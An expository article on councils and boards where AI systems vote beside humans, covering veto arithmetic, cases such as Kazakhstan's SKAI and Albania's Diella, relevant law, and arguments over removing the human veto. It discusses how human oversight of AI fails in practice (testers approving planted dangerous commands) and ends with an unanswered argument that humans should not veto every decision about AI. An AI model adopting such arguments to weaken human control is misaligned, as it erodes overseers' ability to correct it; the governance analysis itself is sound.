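# Decision-making bodies shared by humans and AI systems, without a human veto

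## When does a body shared by humans and AI lack a human veto?

A joint body is a council, board or panel in which humans and AI systems both have authority to decide. Usually an AI system only informs a decision that one or more people make, but on a joint body its vote counts towards the result, as a human member's does. A human veto is the power of the humans to stop a decision they reject. It comes in several forms, and a body can lose some of them and keep others.

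There is no known joint body over which humans hold no veto at all. A few boards and governments have given an AI a seat or a title, and the remaining evidence comes from experiments on mixed decision-making, simulations, and the theory and history of human institutions. The concepts need little evidence, because whether a group of voters can block a decision is a matter of arithmetic that is the same for any kind of voter. It is harder to say when people with the right to block a decision would manage to do so. There is some economic theory on this, a court judgment, and research on people supervising a single AI system, but none of it concerns a joint body.

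### Tool, adviser, observer, member

A body's rules can give an AI system one of four roles. A tool performs an assigned task, such as summarising the papers for a meeting, and takes no position on the outcome. An adviser recommends an outcome. An observer attends meetings and may contribute to discussion but has no vote. A member votes or decides certain matters alone, and the body must count its vote or recognise its decision.

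An AI system's title is a poor guide to its role on a board. In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave a system named Aiden Insight a place at its board meetings. The announcement uses "AI Advisor" in its headline but describes the system as a non-voting observer in its text (IHC, 2024). In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced a digital board member with voting rights.

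An AI system is a member of the body if reversing its answer can change the outcome while every human vote stays the same. An adviser affects the outcome only by influencing how people vote, so reversing its answer makes no difference when those votes are fixed.

The scales that researchers use for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) do not show whether a system has a vote on a shared body. The five-step scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ends with a user who only watches the agent work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one on which the AI rises from consultant to collaborator. Both scales sort systems by how much they do without a human. But an agent can run a project for weeks without having a vote anywhere, while a model that answers one yes-or-no question a month is a member if the body's rules count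 its answer. On these scales, "observer" and "operator" also refer to human users, whereas on a joint body an observer is an AI system without a vote, and the operator is the organisation that runs an AI member and can change, replace or switch it off.

### Four kinds of human veto

Voting theory precisely defines the power to block a decision. *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) follows the standard approach, describing a voting rule by sorting every possible group of voters into winning coalitions, which can pass a decision, and losing ones, which cannot. A winning coalition stays winning when more voters join it. A voter has a veto if every winning coalition includes that voter, as with each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Several voters can together block a decision if all the other voters combined do not form a winning coalition.

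The humans on a joint body can hold three kinds of veto, which differ in how many of them must object. Under an individual veto, any one human member can block a decision. A majority veto requires more than half of the human members to object. A united veto requires all of them, so it fails if even one human sides with the AI members. If every human member holds an individual veto, then a majority of the humans can also block a decision, and so can all of them together. The reverse does not hold, so a body can lose the individual and majority vetoes and still keep the united one.

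The outside override is the power of humans who are not members, such as a parliament, a court or an owner, to cancel a decision the body has taken. It does not depend on the count of votes, so it can exist even where the human members have no veto. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could hold limited governing authority, and sets two conditions for such an override. Identifiable human institutions must hold it, and using it must not require abilities that those institutions lack. On this view, an override that belongs to "society" in general, with no institution to exercise it, fails the first condition, and one that a court could use only by checking reasoning its judges cannot follow fails the second.

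In the strict sense, a joint body without a human veto has none of the four. A body that lacks only some of them needs a more exact description, such as "without a majority veto".

### The blocking test and the nine-seat council

Let *h* be the number of human members, *a* the number of AI members and *q* the number of yes votes needed to pass a decision. Each member has one vote. The threshold *q* is fixed, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

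If all the humans vote no, at most *a* yes votes remain. The united humans can therefore block exactly when

*a* < *q*.

If only *m* humans vote no, the AI members and the other humans can still supply *a* + *h* − *m* yes votes. Those *m* humans can block for certain only when

*a* + *h* − *m* < *q*.

For a majority veto, *m* is the smallest majority of the human members. For an individual veto, *m* is 1, and the condition holds only if *q* equals *a* + *h*, meaning that the body decides by unanimity. A body with a lower threshold can still give one person a veto, but it needs a special rule for that person, like the Security Council's.

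A council with five human and four AI members that decides by simple majority has *h* = 5, *a* = 4 and *q* = 5. If three humans object, up to six members can still vote yes, and if four object, up to five can, which is enough to pass a proposal. The humans can be certain of blocking it only if all five object, which leaves at most four yes votes. The council therefore has a united veto but no majority or individual veto. Three humans could block with certainty only if the threshold were at least seven.

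Humans without a veto can still win a vote. Three human objectors prevail if two of the other six members join them, and four prevail if one of the other five does. How often they get that support depends a good deal on the AI members. If the four AI members form a bloc, meaning that they always vote the same way, they need the support of only one human, no matter which, to overrule the other four.

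Now suppose that the council gives one human seat to an AI system, so that *h* = 4 and *a* = 5. The five AI members can then pass any decision alone, even if every human opposes it. Before the change, the five humans could pass or block any decision if they agreed. The remaining four can do neither without help from an AI member. The humans lose both powers together because, under this voting rule, the groups that can block a decision are exactly the groups that can pass one. Valentiner and Volić set out this property, which holds for some voting rules, including a simple majority among an odd number of equal votes.

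A council can lose its human veto without any change of membership if its voting rule counts only the votes cast. If two of the original council's five humans miss a meeting, the four AI members outnumber the three remaining humans and can pass a decision without any human's vote.

### Formal and effective vetoes

The blocking test applies to a body's rules and detects a formal veto, which is a right to stop a decision. People who have that right may not be able to use it.

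A board of humans might always follow its AI adviser's recommendation on every item, even though the rules give the AI system no vote and let the humans keep their vetoes. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a comparable arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for loan applicants. Banks made the lending decisions, but a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law. The court reasoned that the law's protection would otherwise have a gap, because the agency would escape the duties of a decision-maker and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

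The ruling protects loan applicants but does not make advisers voting members. Even if a board always follows an adviser's advice, the adviser is not a member and the board is not a joint body. Whether the humans on that board have an effective veto is a separate question. A record of agreement is not enough to answer it, because the advice may have been good, so one would need to know how the board responds to bad advice.

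Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands when Claude Code, its programming tool, asked for permission to run them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the tool and, once in each session, replaced a request with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The exact numbers call for some caution, since the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check. Users also rejected 39% of requests when the same tool presented a whole plan for approval,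 and a proposal before a council looks more like a plan than like one command in a long series. Still, the experiment shows that people can hold a veto over each command and let through most of the dangerous ones.

Lack of time can have a similar effect. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes ten levels of automation. At the sixth, a human has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. If the nine-seat council allowed one minute for objections, the humans would formally keep their united veto, but all five would have to read the proposal, agree to object and register their objections within that minute. If any one of them stayed silent, the proposal would pass. A minute might be enough for a narrow and familiar question, such as whether to halt a payment, but it would not be enough for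 a budget. A time limit therefore does not abolish a veto by itself, and whether it is long enough depends on what the humans have to find out before it expires.

A veto can also fail because its holders know too little to use it, however much time they have. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard analysis from the economics of firms, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth pursuing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because their interests partly overlap and a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate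 therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the superior understands one case in ten and the subordinate nine in ten, the subordinate in effect decides 81% of the time, although the superior could have overruled every proposal.

The superior in this model approves because that is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is lazy or careless. Urging her to be more vigilant would not change her choice unless it also made it easier for her to find out more. Aghion and Tirole add that real authority shifts to the subordinate when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree unanimously before they intervene. The united veto of the nine-seat council requires such unanimity from its five human members. If each had an even chance of understanding a proposal, independently of the others, all five would understand it in one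 case out of 32. In practice, members who understood would try to persuade those who did not, so the true figure should be higher, but persuasion also takes time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it.

An off switch can stop decisions without being a veto under the body's rules. Suppose a council has four human and five AI members, passes decisions with five votes, and has an operator who can switch the AI members off. If the operator switches off one AI member before a vote, the other four need a human vote to pass anything, so the humans can block a decision by voting together. Using the switch after the vote doesn't undo the decision, which stands until somebody with an outside override cancels it. The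 switch also belongs to the operator, so the human members can use this power only by persuading the operator to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a highest level of autonomy at which an emergency switch is the user's only means of involvement, and it leaves open what happens after the switch is used. In this council, one result of switching off all five AI members would be that the four humans could not pass anything either, if the threshold stayed at five. An operator's switch may therefore amount to an effective veto over some decisions, but it is neither a veto held by the human members nor an outside override.

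*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively, most of which also apply to a veto. The person needs causal power, so that intervening makes a real difference; a broken stop button offers only what the paper calls a pseudo-option. The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see what needs stopping and how. The third condition is self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive and to act on one's own decision. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person must want to reduce the risk. This condition suits an overseer, whose job is to prevent harm, better than a voting member, because someone who understands a decision and could stop it still has a veto even if they prefer to let it pass.

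A veto is effective if its holders have the means, knowledge and time to use it. "Human veto" without an adjective refers to the formal power to stop a decision, which anyone can confirm by reading the rules and applying the blocking test. Whether a veto is effective depends on how people behave, so a claim that it is effective needs evidence of the kind that planted commands provide.

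## Which institutions have given an AI a seat, and what does the law allow?

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has the best-documented board on which an AI system votes beside human directors. Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister but no vote in the cabinet. The facts of both cases come from official reports, statutes and the press, which describe what each institution announced and how lawyers responded but provide very little evidence of whether the systems decide well.

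### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, manages the state's holdings in energy, mining, transport and telecommunications. It has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). Its AI director, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), joined the board on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to the country's president a few days later. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI's vote extends to strategic and financial decisions.

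SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and the fund has given it the board's papers from 2008 onward. It first took part in a meeting in October 2025. According to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI told that meeting that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, figures that an adviser could also have supplied.

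Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a government briefing in January 2026 that each board meeting deals with three to seven items, and that SKAI produces a conclusion on each item and votes on that basis. By then, SKAI had taken part in six meetings and, like the other directors, had voted "for" on practically every item, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

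That makes between 18 and 42 votes, and Ospanov did not point to any that changed a result. Where all the humans were in favour, SKAI's vote could not have changed the result. It is also unclear whether SKAI agreed because it judged each proposal sound or because it had learned from seventeen years of papers what this board usually approves. Boards often settle their disputes before they vote, so weak proposals may never have reached SKAI.

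### Did the human directors keep their veto?

The blocking test needs a voting rule. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Изменения и дополнения в Устав АО «Самрук-Қазына»* (2021), a set of amendments to the fund's charter, lists who sits on the board but gives no rule for ordinary votes or ties. The test therefore assumes that each director has one vote and that a decision needs a majority of all directors.

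At the end of 2025 the board had seven humans and SKAI, so *h* = 7, *a* = 1 and *q* = 5. If all seven humans object, only SKAI's vote remains and the proposal fails. If four object, the other three and SKAI can supply only four yes votes, one too few. The humans therefore had a united veto and a majority veto, but no individual veto, since even three objectors could be outvoted.

The united veto does not depend on the assumed rule, because a single AI vote cannot pass a motion that needs two or more. The majority veto is less secure, since one AI vote combined with a chair's casting vote can override a majority of the humans. Many boards give the chair a casting vote, and the prime minister chairs this one. If Samruk-Kazyna has such a rule, four humans could vote no while the prime minister, two other humans and SKAI vote yes, and the prime minister could then break the tie in favour. Without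 SKAI, the motion would have failed by four votes to three.

SKAI's vote could have mattered more in its first months. The board had six members, all human, just before SKAI joined, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). On a board of seven the assumed rule requires four votes, so SKAI's vote would decide if the humans split three against three. Another human director joined on 20 December, which raised the threshold to five, but the attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that this director took part in none of the three meetings left in the year. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. At the last three meetings, SKAI's vote could no longer have carried a proposal that split the other six humans evenly, but it would have decided the outcome if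 four of them were in favour and two against. By the definition used here, SKAI was a member of the board, at least as the board itself counted votes.

The government also has outside powers over the board as the fund's only shareholder. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012), it elects the directors and can end their terms early. The board also needs its approval for certain decisions, such as the price and number of shares when the fund floats one of its companies, so the government can block those. For other decisions, it can at least remove SKAI before the next vote.

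SKAI also differs from an outside director because the fund's management runs it, and the board's job is to supervise that management. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, and Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's group, owns the servers.

### The regulator's objection

The Kazakh association of minority shareholders, QAMS, asked the country's financial regulator whether an AI system could be a director. The regulator said no, in a reply that QAMS made public in January 2026. Under Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person (a human being, not a legal entity) may sit on a board. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the regulator as adding that the rule applies to every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. The regulator also wrote that an independent director needs professional judgement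 and personal responsibility, and must meet set criteria of independence.

The reply is a regulator's reading of the law, not a court judgment, and the fund could try to dispute it using its own statute. Company law applies to Samruk-Kazyna unless that statute provides otherwise, and the statute now requires the board to use an AI system in its activities. Parliament appears to have added this requirement through an amending law of 9 January 2026, which took effect six months after publication.

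But a board can use a system in its work without electing it as a member. A board that asked SKAI for a briefing before each vote would comply with the new sentence. The same article still describes the board as a chairman and members whom the shareholder elects, and doesn't mention an AI system among them. The amendment therefore looks more like a legal basis for an AI adviser than an exception to the natural-person rule.

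If the regulator is right, SKAI's votes presumably have no legal effect. Anyone with standing to challenge a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote could then argue that it never had a majority. Decisions that all the humans supported would hardly be affected.

The fund's documents describe SKAI inconsistently. The fund introduced it as a "digital independent member". *Board of Directors*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for 2025, lists SKAI among eight board members but counts only the four human independent directors as independent. Elsewhere in the report, *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform for use in the board's work.

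SKAI kept its seat for at least some months after the regulator's reply. Samruk-Kazyna's website listed it as a director in May 2026. A stock exchange notice from the same month, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the board at eight people, which is correct only if SKAI is counted. Two later reports do not mention SKAI, but they do not say it has lost its seat either. One is a short press report on the board meeting of 27 August, Kazpravda.kz's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026). The other is Kemelova's article of 1 December, in which President Tokayev orders a reform of the fund and criticises ineffective boards of directors. It is uncertain whether SKAI still votes.

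On 12 November 2026 the Kazakh anti-corruption service detained Nurlan Zhakupov, who headed the fund's management and sat on its board, along with the head of the national railway and others. Trend (2026) reports that the authorities suspect them of corruption-related crimes, and that the government named a new head of the fund on 1 December. The report does not connect the suspected crimes with SKAI, so they are not evidence that an AI director fails to prevent corruption or that it helps to expose it.

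### Diella, Albania's "virtual minister"

Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian state's portal for online services. In September 2025, one presidential decree appointed Edi Rama as prime minister and another appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and operating a "virtual minister of artificial intelligence", Diella.

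The government assigned Diella to public procurement, and Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, he also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to the system, whose job was to process data and give quick answers. By this description, Diella is a tool or an adviser.

Diella's work could still matter a great deal to a bidder. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that Diella is meant to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they qualify for a tender. If officials always accepted its findings, a company that failed the check would be excluded before any human had considered its bid. The credit scores in the Court of Justice's SCHUFA case had a similar effect on loan applicants. No one has published a measure of how often Albanian officials depart from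 Diella's findings, and Hoxhaj thought it too early to assess the system.

Criminal proceedings have since reached the agency behind Diella, the National Agency for Information Society. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, placed under house arrest. The allegations, as El País described them in early 2026, range from rigging tenders to kidnapping a technology entrepreneur to force him out of one. El País reports no allegation that anyone manipulated Diella. But the case shows why it matters who operates such a system, because the people who build and run it may have friends to favour even if, as Rama argued, the technology has none.

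The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used for Diella, has brought a separate case. She agreed to appear as the portal's assistant but says nobody asked her about appearing as a minister. *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that she has asked the administrative court to suspend Diella until it rules, and that the government calls the suit meaningless.

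### What the Albanian Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, and that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, and published its reasons on 9 November.

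The challenge failed before the court considered its substance. The members of parliament had used a procedure for reviewing general rules, but the court found no general rule in the contested provisions, because they addressed only the prime minister and did not themselves create new powers or structures. The court considered the complaint that the president had intruded on other institutions' powers to be a dispute over competences, which is a different kind of case. It held that a fifth of the members of parliament could not bring such a case here, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed (Radio Nacional, 2026).

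The court also responded to the argument that Diella was unfit to be a minister. It found that Diella is not a minister, because the decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers or to any constitutional office. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the central passage of the ruling, which describes the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. The constitutional rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it. Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no staff structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

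The opposition argued that an AI system cannot be a minister, and it lost partly because the court agreed that Diella was not one. The government can keep using the title of minister, and Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and operation remain in force. However, the title gives Diella no legal authority, and the Albanian cabinet is not a joint body.

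The court also set limits for AI in public administration generally. Public powers come from the constitution and from statute, and using a technical tool cannot create them, enlarge them or transfer them to anyone else. The court also asked for a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against discrimination, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power.

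The court did not need these remarks to dismiss the case. One judge who agreed with the result objected that the majority had widened the case too far. The judge thought it was enough to find that the decrees contained no general rule, and that ruling on further questions could stop people from bringing them to the court later.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have examined the substance and struck the provisions down. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that calling Diella a minister is more than a matter of image, because the label conflicts with the law on how the government is organised. The majority and the dissenters disagreed about the title and the procedure, but nothing in the reported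 reasons suggests that any of the judges thought an AI system could hold a minister's powers.

### Other seats

The remaining examples are weaker. IHC's system in Abu Dhabi became an observer without a vote in 2024. In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would join its Cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member, which implies that it would not have a vote either.

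The oldest example dates from 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm named VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies and, according to press reports at the time, had a vote. It was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm later described it as an observer. The firm's managing partner also said that the partners had agreed not to invest without VITAL's support. Such an agreement would let VITAL veto investments the humans proposed, but the humans could still refuse any investment it favoured.

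Blockchain organisations come closer to a body without a human veto. Their members hold tokens that carry votes, and many of these organisations let a holder delegate those votes to any account. The voting software counts the tokens behind an account but doesn't check whether a person or a program controls it, so an AI delegate's votes count the same as a human's. Because votes are weighted, the blocking test counts tokens instead of people, and humans can block a proposal only if the AI-controlled accounts have too few tokens behind them to reach the threshold for passing it. Token holders can usually withdraw a delegation, which gives humans a check on the delegate before the next vote.

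### What company law forbids

Kazakhstan's natural-person rule is not unusual. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. An AI system therefore cannot hold a seat on such a company's board, even if the company's charter allows it.

British law also does not allow AI systems to serve as directors, though it is looser about companies. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so another company can hold a second seat. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directorships in 2015, but ten years later ministers had still not brought it into force. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot be a director in its own name and could at most guide the vote of a company that is one.

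These prohibitions cover only the office of director, so they do not stop a board from inviting an AI observer or paying for AI advice. Directors must still decide for themselves, and in Britain section 173 of the Companies Act requires them to exercise independent judgement. A director can study an AI system's recommendation and agree with it without breaching that duty, but one who promised always to vote as the system recommended would struggle to meet it.

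Much less law governs bodies below the board. A company might set up an investment committee of five managers and four AI systems and let it spend up to a fixed sum by majority vote. If this is not a committee of the board, the rules on directors do not address it. As in the nine-seat council, a majority of the human members could not block a decision on their own. But the board would normally still be able to withdraw the committee's authority, and would be responsible for having granted it. A company can therefore give AI systems votes that count, provided that human directors keep authority over the committee.

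Some legislators have gone further for blockchain organisations. Wyoming's 2021 statute lets those formed as limited liability companies leave their management to smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In its original form, the statute also required that someone be able to update those programs. Such a company could lawfully make a particular decision without a human veto, while people could still change the rules for later decisions. Elsewhere the legal position of such organisations is often unsettled, so members who rely on an AI delegate's vote cannot be sure how a court would treat it.

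### Decisions about individual people

European data protection law regulates automated decisions, not whether an AI can have a seat on a decision-making body. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In the third, the statute must provide suitable safeguards.

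Even if Article 22 applied in Kazakhstan, it would not cover most of SKAI's votes, because a fund's investment strategy is not a decision about an individual. It could well apply to a joint body that awards benefits or dismisses staff, but the word "solely" is difficult to apply to a mixed vote. If five humans and four AI systems vote on a dismissal and the humans review the case themselves, the decision is not solely automated. If five AI members outvote four humans, the humans took part but did not determine the result. One could argue that the decision is then automated in substance, much as the Court of Justice looked past the banks' formal role in the SCHUFA case. No court is known to have ruled on such a vote.

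The EU AI Act adds duties for systems in areas that it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and interrupt its operation, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. The same package of proposals would reword Article 22 of the GDPR.

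For a joint body that decides benefit claims, for example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is hard to reconcile with an AI vote that no human can set aside. The human members may not need a veto, though, because the article does not require the overseer to sit on the body. An outside official with the power to override might be enough. A board's decisions on corporate strategy are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act neither forbids an AI vote on them nor sets conditions for human oversight of that vote.

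### Who answers for an automated official decision?

The Albanian court's rule that responsibility stays with whoever holds the power has counterparts elsewhere. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each such decision as the department head's own. This gives the person affected somebody to appeal against, but an official may have to answer for decisions they neither made nor saw. Blame could shift to the human members of a joint body in the same way.

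Without a provision like this, an automated output may not count as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to release him from interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court's judges held that the tax office had made no such decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge dissented and warned that the legal concept of a decision would have to adapt to automation. On the majority's approach, if a public body counted an AI member's vote without statutory authority, a citizen who relied on the result might find that the body had made no legal decision.

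Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. A tax assessment that follows from fixed rules can meet these conditions. A council choosing between policies exercises discretion almost by definition, so the section gives German authorities no basis for leaving such choices entirely to AI systems.

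## What are the arguments for removing the human veto, and for keeping it?

The laws described above mostly give people the final decision. The debate over whether they should rests more on argument than on evidence, because no known study has compared joint bodies that have a human veto with those that lack one. The arguments draw on political philosophy, economics and the history of human institutions. Laboratories and governments have also taken positions on human control of AI, but these are not evidence of what works.

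The arguments concern different kinds of veto. Most of the arguments for removal, even if they succeed, would leave at least one of the four kinds in place. For example, if humans react too slowly, there is reason not to ask the human members before a decision, but a court could still cancel the decision the next day.

### Speed

Some decisions are useful only if they are made within seconds or minutes. Human members cannot read a proposal, discuss it and vote in that time. A body that has to wait for them will act too late, so they should have no veto over these decisions.

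For example, in the market crash of 6 May 2010, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily used futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover, as the two American market regulators reported later that year. No committee could have met in that time, but the exchange did not need an AI member either, because people had written the rule for the pause in advance. Fixed rules cover only the situations people foresaw, so an unfamiliar cyberattack may still require judgement faster than humans can provide it.

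Even then, the human members need not lose all their power. An AI member could freeze a suspicious payment at once, and the humans, though unable to veto the freeze, could lift it the next morning. An outside override would not slow anything down either. The argument justifies taking more power from the humans only where a step is both urgent and irreversible, which is also where a mistake does the most harm. Automated systems can do damage quickly. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Much of what boards decide, such as a strategy or a budget, can wait for a meeting.

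### Abuse of power

Officials sometimes use their positions to enrich themselves or to stay in office. A check restrains them only if they cannot override it. An AI member has no relatives to employ and no career to protect, so it could stop such abuses if the humans could not overrule it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the AI member is independent. The AI member has an operator, as Diella does, and an official who controls the operator can influence the AI member's decisions without overruling it.

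Another problem with the argument from abuse is that it supports giving the AI members a veto, not removing the humans' veto. To stop an abuse, the AI members need the power to block decisions, but they don't need the power to pass them. On the nine-seat council, where five votes pass a proposal, the AI members cannot block anything that all five humans support. If the threshold rose to six, the five humans would need at least one AI member to pass a proposal, and the four AI members would need at least two humans. Any four humans could block a proposal, so both groups would have a veto.

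The exception is an official who abuses the veto, for example by blocking an inquiry into their own conduct. Human institutions usually bar the person concerned from voting. If all the human members are under suspicion, only the AI members are left to vote. This is a good reason to let AI members open an inquiry alone, but not to let them decide its outcome, and a court could keep an outside override.

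In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes a different check, which is people's refusal to cooperate. People who seize power illegitimately have needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems take over that work, the check disappears unless they refuse too. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, which an AI system can do without having a seat or a vote.

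### Commitment

One argument for removing the human veto is that it can make a government's promises believable. Suppose a mine costs 100 to build, and the investor gets back 130 if the government honours the licence and nothing if it seizes the mine. The investor can expect a profit only if the probability that the government keeps its word is above about 77% (100/130). A government that will be tempted to seize the mine may therefore be unable to persuade anyone to build it. If it hands the decision about whether to seize the mine to a body that no human can overrule, it can no longer give in to the temptation, and the investor can believe the promise.

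Unlike the arguments from speed and abuse, this argument applies directly to the outside override, because a parliament that can cancel the body's decisions can also break the promise.

Central banks are the usual precedent. Rost explains that democracies insulate them from politicians because elected officials are constantly tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term, even though this causes inflation. Legislators can still change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do, but the promise of low inflation can be credible because such changes take time and happen in public. The mine's investor likewise needs a probability above 77%, not certainty. A slow and visible override may therefore preserve most of the credibility that removing the veto is meant to provide.

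A defender of the argument could reply that in some countries the ruling party can change any law in an afternoon, so any override there would be quick. But such a government could also threaten the operator or seize the servers, so a promise that depends on an AI member is no more secure than the people who run the AI. Even if the promise were secure, the public would want somebody to be able to cancel the licence if the mine turned out to poison a city's water.

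### Competition

Institutions that wait for human approval act later than rivals that do not, and the faster rivals win customers, investment or battles. Institutions that keep the veto will therefore shrink or give it up, and a company or state that foresees this should give it up early.

Two laboratories have recently accepted delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Neither decision involved a joint body, and a company that wants common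 limits has a reason to stress the disadvantages of acting alone. Still, both companies accepted a delay, so competitive pressure does not always prevent one, at least when it lasts only a few weeks.

Even if the prediction is right, the advice may be bad. Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both keep a human veto and 2 if both drop it, because shared mistakes hurt them both. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each firm earns more by dropping the veto whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 2 instead of 3. They would do better to agree on a common rule. Company law already supplies one for boards, since Delaware requires every director of a corporation formed there to be a natural person.

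A common rule has to cover rivals abroad, and someone has to enforce it. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argues that stopping the creation of AI systems far beyond human ability would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Board seats are easier to observe than model training, because companies usually have to register their directors. But a register does not show whether the directors approve whatever an AI adviser recommends. Competition may therefore erode the veto in practice, as part of a gradual loss of human influence, even if humans formally keep it.

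### Representation

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that minds that run on computers and have interests of their own could have very strong claims to resources and influence. This is partly because there could be a huge number of them, each living on very little, and partly because a single digital mind might benefit far more than a human from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring these minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

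The argument for removing the veto is that those whose interests a body affects should have a say in its decisions, and that a say others can always overrule is poor protection against people who profit from ignoring it. On this argument, humans should not be able to veto every decision about AI systems.

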